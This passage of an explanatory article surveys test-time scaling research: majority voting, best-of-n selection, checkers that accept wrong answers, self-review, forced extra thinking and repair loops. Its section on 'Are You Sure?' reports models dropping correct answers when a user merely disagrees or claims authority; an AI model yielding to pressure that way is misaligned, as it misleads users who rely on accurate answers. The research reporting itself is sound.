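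Making one model's attempts more varied is less reliable. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that any extra chance of a right answer raises pass@k, whereas the vote improves in the long run only if the right answer becomes more common than every wrong one. Extra variety can hurt the vote by taking attempts away from a right answer that was narrowly ahead.

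### Votes that improve and then decline

With more attempts, the vote gets better on some problems and worse on others, so its average accuracy can rise and then fall. Chen and colleagues found this when GPT-3.5 answered several sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the model had to decide whether the evidence supported each of 500 factual claims, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. As the number of attempts grew from 2 to 1,000, the vote's accuracy rose and then declined.

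Two of the claims show why. The model answered one correctly 67% of the time, so the vote settled on the right answer. On the other, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and the same wrong answer 56% of the time, so more attempts made the vote more likely to be wrong.

A numerical example shows the same effect. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers, and the model's probability of answering correctly is 0.8 for 60% of the questions and 0.4 for the other 40%.

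| Attempts | Vote right on easier questions | Vote right on harder questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 21.3% | 68.3% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 60.8% |

The answers to the easier questions settle first because 0.8 is further from one half than 0.4 is. After that, more attempts change only the answers to the harder questions, and make them worse. In the long run the vote scores 60%, which is lower than a single attempt scores.

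For tests with two such groups, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes. If a share *α* of the questions has success rate *p*₁ above one half and the rest have *p*₂ below it, the formula is

*K* = 2 · ln[*α*(2*p*₁ − 1) / ((1 − *α*)(1 − 2*p*₂))] / ln[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]

In the example this is 2 · ln 4.5 / ln 1.5, or 7.4, which rounds to seven votes. The formula applies when accuracy rises and then falls. If the harder questions are the ones further from one half, accuracy can instead fall first and recover later, as it did in their simulation with success rates of 0.65 and 0.1. (Their theorem on these shapes prints the condition on the share of easy questions the wrong way round, but their simulations fit the account given here.)

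These results come from an old model and questions with few options. On harder, open-ended questions, wrong attempts can spread across more answers, and Komiyama and colleagues report that voting usually keeps improving, with a few exceptions. The same limit applies in both cases, but the number of questions with a popular wrong answer differs.

### Choosing by score

A vote can't return a right answer that appears only once in 100 attempts, but a checker that scores each answer can if it scores the right one highest. Developers often use a reward model for this, which is trained to rate the quality of answers with a number. Taking the highest-scoring of *n* attempts is called best-of-*n*.

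Choosing the highest-scoring answer out of many also favours wrong answers that the reward model overrates. Such answers may be rare, but more attempts make it more likely that at least one will appear. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-*n* as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

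If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the highest of *n* scores is roughly *μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *n*). As *n* grows, the spread matters more relative to the mean. Suppose right answers to a problem have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Attempts | Highest score among right answers | Highest score among wrong answers |
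|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

With ten attempts, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be right. The two sides draw level at around 90 attempts, and from then on a wrong answer increasingly has the top score. In general, if wrong answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, the crossover comes at about

*n* = exp[(*μ*_right − *μ*_wrong)² / (2(*σ*_wrong − *σ*_right)²)]

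This is a rough guide, because it treats both groups as having *n* members and the approximation for the highest score is poor when *n* is small. If the right answers have the larger spread, or the spreads are equal and the right answers have the higher mean, more attempts eventually make success nearly certain. The failure rate then usually falls as a power law, which is slower than the exponential fall with a perfect checker.

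Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts per problem. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This combination can make best-of-*n* improve at first and then get worse as *n* grows, which happened on some sets of problems.

A similar result holds without assuming bell curves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that as attempts increase, the accuracy of best-of-*n* on a problem approaches the share of right answers among the highest-scoring ones. If only 60% of the top-scoring answers are right, accuracy approaches 60%, however good the reward model is at lower scores.

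Weighting votes by score doesn't remove the ceiling, because a common answer with a mediocre score can still outweigh a rare one with a perfect score. Suppose 10% of attempts give the right answer with a weight of 1, and 30% give a wrong answer with a weight of 0.5. The wrong answer wins, with 15 points per 100 attempts against 10 for the right one. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a weighted vote can fail this way even if every score is exactly accurate.

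Whether scoring or voting works better depends on the scoring model. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting beat best-of-*n*, which picks the highest-scored answer, on MATH, AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. This held for models with and without long reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues for scoring because a strong scoring model can pick out right answers that are too rare to win a vote. It also found that, on realistic compute budgets, scoring models that only output a score give better results for the same compute than those that write out their reasoning.

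### What newer checkers have gained

For agents that repair software or work in a terminal, voting is rarely possible because no two attempts are the same. Much of the recent work on checkers is about these tasks. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), two models each attempted all 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. Picking an attempt at random fixed 22.6% of the faults for one model and 39.6% for the other. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have fixed 51.4% and 65.6%.

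A general-purpose model can serve as a checker by rating each attempt, but the ratings tend to be coarse. For example, the model might give one attempt a 5 with 90% probability and a 4 with 10%, and another a 5 with 60% and a 4 with 40%. A checker that records the most likely rating gives both a 5. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability-weighted average, which is 4.9 for the first attempt and 4.6 for the second.

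One test used two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which was correct. Over 100 repetitions, a five-point rating gave both attempts the same score 88 times. The weighted average on a 20-point scale never tied, and it favoured the correct attempt 77 times.

Their full method compares attempts in pairs, repeats each comparison, and rates three aspects separately: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed errors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker and five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, the method raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always picking the best attempt would have given 92.1%, so the method achieved 38% of the possible gain. On a set of medical record tasks, the score rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

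On SWE-bench Verified, the checker chose among three attempts at each task, one from each of three models. The models averaged 76.1%, the checker's choices scored 78.2%, and perfect choices would have scored 84.4%. Always using Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, would have scored 76.8%, so the checker gained 1.4 points over the best single model.

A small checker with specialised training can do better than a large general one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter checker trained on annotated examples of agents' failures, and compares it with several general-purpose models choosing among the same sets of attempts.

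| Checker | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Scout was 0.6 points ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash, or three problems out of 500. Its lead was much larger on the terminal tasks, where most of its training examples came from.

Running a checker more times on the same attempts also has limited benefit. When Kwok and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per pair from one to 16, the share of pairs in which the checker preferred the correct attempt rose only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation in the ratings, but it doesn't correct errors that the checker makes every time.

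Using several different checkers doesn't fully solve this, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared eight models' verdicts on MATH problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. A majority vote can therefore be less reliable than a single checker. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each checker accepts a right answer 90% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 40% are convincing enough that each checker accepts them 70% of the time, and no checker accepts the rest. About 76% of the answers a single checker accepts are then right. If the checkers otherwise err independently, a majority of a large number of them accepts nearly all the right answers but also nearly all the convincing wrong ones, so only about 71% of the answers it accepts are right.

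A single checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 28% of the wrong ones, so 76% of the answers it accepts are right. A majority vote of a very large panel accepts all the right answers and the 40% of wrong answers that are convincing, so only 71% of the answers it accepts are right. According to Iyengar, extra checkers lower this share whenever they multiply the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than the rate for right ones. The checkers met that condition on the MATH problems but not on the graduate-level science questions.

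It is therefore hard to say in general whether to spend money on more attempts or more checks. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested was at least 2.5 points below the best possible split in at least one setting. A method that first measured the models and checkers on a small set of problems with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best split on new problems.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

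Many checkers only accept or reject answers, and most of them accept some wrong ones. In *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, a model trained to predict whether a software patch would pass its tests was right 77.59% of the time, but 28% of the patches it accepted were wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, worked out what false passes do to retrying. On a given problem, let *a* be the chance that an attempt is right and the checker accepts it, and let *f* be the chance that the attempt is a false pass. The user stops at the first accepted answer. Within *k* attempts, the chances of ending up with each kind are

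right answer: [*a*/(*a* + *f*)] · [1 − (1 − *a* − *f*)ᵏ]

false pass: [*f*/(*a* + *f*)] · [1 − (1 − *a* − *f*)ᵏ]

The second bracket is the chance that the checker accepts any of the attempts, and it grows with *k*. The first bracket doesn't contain *k*, so retrying makes the user more likely to get an answer, but the share of false passes among accepted answers to that problem stays at *f*/(*a* + *f*). If an attempt has a 2% chance of being right and accepted and a 6% chance of being a false pass, three-quarters of accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts the user allows.

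When a checker rejects some right answers, false passes make up a larger share of the answers it accepts. If *a* is 0.60 and *f* is 0.02, that share is 3.2%. It would be 6.3% if the checker wrongly rejected half of the right answers. With no false passes, such rejections would only mean more retries.

With few attempts and a good checker, false passes do little harm. Iyengar shows that they lower the share of right answers by at most the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of accepting a wrong answer, compared with an otherwise identical checker that makes no false passes. With five attempts and a 1% chance, the loss is at most five percentage points.

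Stroebl and colleagues measured false passes on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests per task. The original tests served as the checker, and a program that passed them but failed the extended tests counted as a false pass. Most models made at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

The errors were often ordinary ones that the original tests missed. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program, which sorted number words, dropped duplicates.

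Weaker models had a larger share of false passes among their accepted programs, which limits how much they can gain from retrying. For several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries would let those models catch up. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, at least one in ten accepted programs was wrong.

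Iyengar found that checkers accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers, which seems to contradict the previous result. Both can be true because one percentage is a share of wrong answers and the other is a share of accepted answers. Suppose a weak model is wrong on 70% of attempts and the tests accept 10% of those wrong answers, while a strong model is wrong on 10% of attempts and the tests accept 30% of those. If the tests accept every right answer, false passes make up 19% of accepted answers for the weak model and 3% for the strong one, because the strong model makes far fewer errors.

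### How many attempts to allow

Across many problems, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises with the number of attempts, because the problems that need more attempts are mostly hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. For any single problem, that share stays the same however many attempts are made.

Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best limit on attempts when accepted wrong answers carry a penalty. They gave each right answer a value of 1, each problem without an accepted answer a value of 0, and each accepted wrong answer a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They assumed computing cost nothing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and across their experiments it was often under ten. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

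The best limit on attempts was much higher for some models. False passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. These are all older models tested on writing short functions, so the exact limits may not apply to current agents.

A made-up test of 100 problems shows how such a limit arises. On each of 50 easy problems, an attempt has a 60% chance of being right and accepted and a 2% chance of being a false pass. On each of 50 hard problems, those chances are 2% and 6%. A false pass lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it.

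| Limit on attempts | Right answers | False passes | No accepted answer | Right answers minus false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 27.00 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 7.1 | 49.5 | 36.18 |
| 3 | 48.5 | 9.8 | 41.7 | 38.67 |
| 4 | 50.9 | 12.2 | 36.9 | 38.71 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 14.4 | 33.4 | 37.88 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 32.63 |
| No limit | 60.9 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 21.77 |

The best limit is four attempts. Each attempt at an easy problem gains 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 on average, and each attempt at a hard one loses 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. After three attempts, only 2.7 easy problems are still without an accepted answer, compared with 38.9 hard ones. A fourth attempt at all these problems gains 1.59 on the easy ones and loses 1.56 on the hard ones, so it is barely worthwhile. By the fifth attempt, only one easy problem is left, and the losses are more than twice the gains.

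With no limit on attempts, the result is worse than with a single attempt. Someone who trusted the tests wouldn't notice, because the model eventually passes them on all 100 problems.

The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a false pass does. If it does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit is two attempts. If it does four times as much, the best limit is one, and above 7.75 times, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. If false passes do no harm, there is no reason to stop.

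Better tests also change the limit on retries. If extra tests cut the chance of a false pass on a hard problem from 6% to 1%, each attempt at a hard problem would gain 0.01 on average instead of losing 0.04. If computing were free and the penalty for a false pass stayed the same, the user could then retry every problem until an answer passed the tests.

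## Asking again in the same conversation

People often reply to a bad answer instead of starting over. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 159,134 ChatGPT queries for *RefineBench*, a test of how well models revise their work, and found that about a tenth asked for some kind of revision. Asking again in the same conversation changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers, because the prompt now includes the earlier answer. The chance of success can rise if the user's reply contains something useful, or fall if the earlier answer leads the model to repeat its mistake.

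### Asking for a second look

The simplest replies, such as "are you sure?" or "check your work", add no information about the problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested such replies in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for mistakes, and then answered again with the review still in the conversation. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts).

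| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

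Unguided reviews never raised a score. The table's last column follows the method of some earlier papers that had reported large gains. In those papers, the model stopped once its answer matched the answer key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reviewing, close to the 89.7% in the table.

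Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. All three lowered the scores, and the smallest drop was half a point, for GPT-4-Turbo with the best wording. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

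*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports the FlipFlop experiment, which looked at how the wording of a challenge affects the result. The experiment covered ten models, seven classification tasks and five challenges, in 67,640 conversations. The simulated user challenged every answer, right or wrong.

| Challenge | Answers that changed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
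| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| The user has a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher said that the answer is wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

Adding "I don't think so" to the plain question "are you sure?" nearly tripled the loss of accuracy. The three most harmful challenges all assert that the answer is wrong. After the plain question alone, the models changed 36.4% of their wrong answers and 24.8% of their right ones. Accuracy still fell because most first answers were right, and a changed wrong answer could still be wrong. Averaged over all the challenges, accuracy fell by 6.4 points for GPT-4 and 24.8 points for Claude 2.

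These are all old models, and the experiments do not cover someone who already knows that the answer is wrong. The traveller who tried the formula on a known date and saw it fail can complain without risking a right answer. The danger is in software that automatically asks the model to check its answer and returns the new one unchecked, because this can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When a review pays off

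Zhang (2026) gives the arithmetic of a review in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers, *R* the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy then changes by

(1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*

This is positive only if *A* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*), so the same reviewing skill can help a weak model and harm a strong one. If GPT-4 starts at 95.5% on GSM8K, a review has to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to raise its accuracy. If *R* and *H* stayed the same, repeated reviews would move the accuracy towards *R*/(*R* + *H*), whether it started above or below that value. Further rounds would then change which answers were wrong but not, on average, how many.

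Two of Zhang's results fall on opposite sides of this threshold. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, corrected 48.1% of its wrong GSM8K answers and changed 4.2% of its right ones to wrong ones, which puts the break-even point at a starting accuracy of 92%. It started at 79.5%, so review raised its accuracy by 6.5 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right ones to wrong ones, for a break-even point of 86.5%. It started at 89.3%, and review lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points even though it corrected 122 answers.

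Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. A review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. These results are much better than those from 2023, but some of the gains probably come from poor first answers. The largest gain on GSM8K was Llama-3.1-8B's, from 17.4% to 43.0%. In the records of Brown and colleagues, the slightly older Llama-3-8B was usually right on most GSM8K problems, which suggests that Zhang's setup lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first score and that the second pass partly made up for it. Token limits were also tight in some runs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached the limit on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts at GSM8K, so its results reflect unfinished reasoning.

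The wording of the review instruction still matters in these newer models. Zhang gave 11 of them five different review instructions for the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered the average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and instructions that pushed for a change made more answers wrong than they corrected.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that reviews help if the temperature is zero and the prompt does not hint that the answer is wrong. It covers four models and gives no error bars. The two conditions can't be sufficient, because Huang and colleagues had used both with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 and the scores still fell. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether reviews help depends on the task, which fits Zhang's split between BoolQ and the other two tests. A model can check some answers against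 explicit constraints, but it gets nothing new to check when it rereads a passage and changes a yes to a no.

A program can also decide case by case whether to ask for a review. Zhang trained classifiers to make this choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier brought no gain. Zhang regards these results as exploratory, partly because missing records make it impossible to fully confirm that the test data were separate.

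### Reasoning models and forced extra thinking

Asking models to revise their answers without feedback made little difference in a test by Lee and colleagues. They gave 34 models, including reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already review their work before answering, up to four chances to improve their answers to 1,000 difficult questions, from mathematics to law essays. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist averaging about ten items. Without feedback, the share of passing answers changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points from the first answer to the fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3%.

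Most of the models that improved by more than one point were commercial reasoning models, so reasoning may help a little. Gains were larger in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by about 70% after the first answer, and its later reviews were superficial, mostly confirming that the existing solution was consistent instead of trying another approach.

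The same thing happens within a single attempt. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and checked whether its later reasoning, or reflection, changed that answer. Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. Keeping the answer was often correct, since many first answers were right. Even so, the reasoning after the first possible answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

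Reflection seems to be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions cut off after one to six possible answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest version than on the shortest. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

A developer can also force a model to keep thinking. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whenever a 32-billion-parameter model was about to finish its reasoning, the software removed the marker that ends it and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the "Wait" and found three. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the method raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%. It stopped helping at around six additions, and too many could send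 the model into repetitive loops.

The AIME has 30 problems, so the gain was two problems. On 500 easier mathematics problems, the gain was 0.4 points. Muennighoff and colleagues argued that thinking for longer works better than voting among independent attempts, but the votes in their comparison came from the model before they trained it on 1,000 worked solutions. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of longer thinking with the benefit of the training.

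In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) re-examined the method. With s1, accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. Wu then ran four other models three times each.

| Model | First answer | After one "Wait" | After two | Same answer after the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
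| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain, 3.3 points, equals one more AIME problem solved per run. R1-distill-Qwen-32B, the only one of the four models that reasons at length by default, gained nothing and almost never changed its answer. Wu also found that most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking came from low scores at short lengths, where models were cut off before they had finished. Accuracy therefore rises steeply with length until the model has enough room to finish.

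Two papers from 2026 report similar limits. *Budget Internalization* added "Wait" to the reasoning of a Qwen3.5-4B model that had learned to work within about 4,000 tokens. The model wrote more, but its accuracy did not start rising again, as it normally would with longer reasoning. *More Yap Less Meaning* found that longer self-correction was correlated with lower accuracy in small models, whether or not they were reasoning models, though harder questions could cause both.

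### Repair loops

A repair loop gives the model feedback before it tries again, usually the output of a failed test. Two influential early papers, both from 2023, reported gains from such loops over a model that answers once. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, the model criticises its own answer and uses the criticism to rewrite it. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model writes a note after each failure about what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt.

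Huang and colleagues objected to the results of both Reflexion and Self-Refine. Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA depended on the answer key and disappeared when Huang and colleagues removed it. Self-Refine's first prompt left out instructions that appeared later in its feedback. On one task, writing sentences that contain given concepts, the published scores were 44.0% for a single answer and 67.0% after refinement. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8%, and refinement lowered that to 75.1%.

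The first objection does not apply to programming when a test suite exists, because a developer can run the tests at any time. But a repair loop makes several attempts, and several independent attempts would also beat one. Huang and colleagues had compared independent attempts with debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, three copies giving nine responses in total scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

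In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair loops with independent attempts on an equal budget. In the repair loop, the model wrote several programs, ran the tests, explained each failure and wrote repairs. They measured the budget in programs, counting both originals and repairs.

Whether repairing programs worked better than writing new ones depended on how the attempts were split between first programs and repairs. On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more tasks with ten first programs and one repair of each than with 20 independent programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 independent programs. Ten new programs are more likely to include one that is nearly right than ten repairs of a program that takes the wrong approach.

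At best, repair put GPT-4 ahead by 8% on APPS and Code Llama ahead by 10% on HumanEval's 164 short Python problems. GPT-3.5's gains on APPS were marginal overall but reached 34% on the hardest problems. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a score of 30% to 33%. Olausson and colleagues could not predict when repair would work better than writing a new program, because a model that is better at repairing a given program also tends to be better at writing it from scratch.

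### Do repairs get worse with each attempt?

In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) measured how quickly repeated repairs become less effective. They had 18 models write a program for each HumanEval problem and then repair it up to five times based on error messages. They report that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts.

"Effectiveness" has a specific meaning here, which Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025) had set out in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*. It is the number of problems solved at an attempt divided by the number still unsolved before it, so it is the next-attempt chance measured on a repair loop. Adnan and Kuhn fit it with an exponential, *E*(*t*) = *E*₀e^(−*λt*), where *t* counts the repairs and *λ* is the decay rate. The effectiveness has then fallen by *θ*% after

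*t* = ln[100/(100 − *θ*)] / *λ*

repairs. For one version of GPT-3.5, *λ* was 0.755, so half the effectiveness was gone after 0.9 repairs and 80% after 2.1. The exponential fit very well for 13 of the 18 models and poorly for three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed no curve, because it solved every problem within two attempts.

The next-attempt chance falls even when attempts are independent and never get worse, because the problems left over are harder. A falling chance therefore doesn't show that each repair is worse than the one before. In the invented test of 100 problems, where attempts are independent, the chance starts at 45.4% and drops to 18.8%, 11.6% and 8.9% after one, two and three failures, which are losses of 58%, 74% and 80% from the starting value. An exponential fitted to the first six attempts has a decay rate of about 0.6 and an *R*² of 0.95, which would count as an excellent fit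 on Adnan and Kuhn's scale.

The decay curve therefore can't show whether repairs are getting worse. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn had similarly suggested that strong models fix the tractable problems early and leave few for later attempts.

Adnan and Kuhn's second experiment is better evidence. They kept the budget at six attempts but cleared the conversation partway through and gave the model the original problem again. They did this when the fitted curve had fallen by either 50% or 80%, which for most models was after one to three repairs. The table shows six of the nine models.

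| Model | Repairs only | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

Seven of the nine models improved with the earlier fresh start and two got slightly worse, while all nine improved with the later one. One problem is worth 0.6 points, and when Adnan, Xu and Kuhn repeated a similar loop three times, the scores had a standard deviation of around one point. The smaller gains could therefore be due to chance, but the gains of eight to ten points are much harder to explain that way.

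A changing pool of problems can't explain these gains either, because both versions used the same problems and the same number of attempts. So for some models, another repair helped less than starting over. The experiment doesn't show whether the first repairs were worthwhile, because no version made all six attempts independently.

### Repairs against independent retries

Yuvraj Verma ran that missing comparison in July 2026 on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, using the four retry prompts described at the start. The test was MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. For each task, the model wrote one program at temperature zero and then had up to eight retries, stopping when a program passed. The scores are the share of tasks solved by the end.

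| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a diagnosis in prose first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, a repair loop with test output gained 12.2 points over no retries. Independent retries gained 18.3, so showing the model its failed program and the test output reduced the gain by 6.1 points. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the results of the four kinds of retry were too close to tell apart.

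The test output itself added little. It changed the score by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points compared with the bare notice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The design slightly favoured the test output, because the failing inputs came from the same tests that determined the score.

Verma's explanation is that models anchor on the failed program, so about a third to two-thirds of their repairs were near-copies of it. If half the retries are copies that fail again, the other half have to succeed twice as often as independent retries to match their overall success rate. A near-copy can still be correct, though. Changing =A2+90 to =A2+89 alters only two characters but fixes the traveller's formula. The copying rates therefore show only that models make small edits, and the evidence that those edits were often not enough comes from the scores.

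A longer prompt could also have confused such small models. To check this, Verma placed two solved examples from other tasks before the question. The examples made no measurable difference, so prompt length is unlikely to be the cause. Asking for a diagnosis in prose cut near-copies by about a third and gave the best score of the three repair prompts at 3B and 7B. It also used 5.5 times as many output tokens as independent retries at 1.5B and 2.5 times as many at 7B.

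A second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder, also did worse with the bare notice, losing 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 at 6.7 billion. Across six setups, the loss shrank steadily as the model's first-attempt score rose, and Verma suggests it would vanish for models slightly stronger than the 7B model.

Part of that trend arises because a stronger model has fewer failed tasks on which to lose points. Dividing each loss by the share of tasks the model first failed gives 14% to 18% for the four weakest setups, 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for the 7B Qwen model. The penalty still appears to shrink as models get stronger, but only the two strongest setups show this, and two of the six setups are the same model at different numerical precision.

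Each retry in this experiment showed the model only its latest failed program. A real conversation may contain five failed programs and five complaints, and these results don't show whether that is worse. Verma also didn't try giving the model the test output without the failed program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the output would have helped if the model had nothing to copy.

### When feedback is worth having

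Most of these negative results come from small or old models. Verma found clear losses in models with 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters writing single Python functions. Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-4 and earlier models on self-contained programs. Starting over discards more work in a large software project, where a failed attempt may contain hours of correct work and one broken line.

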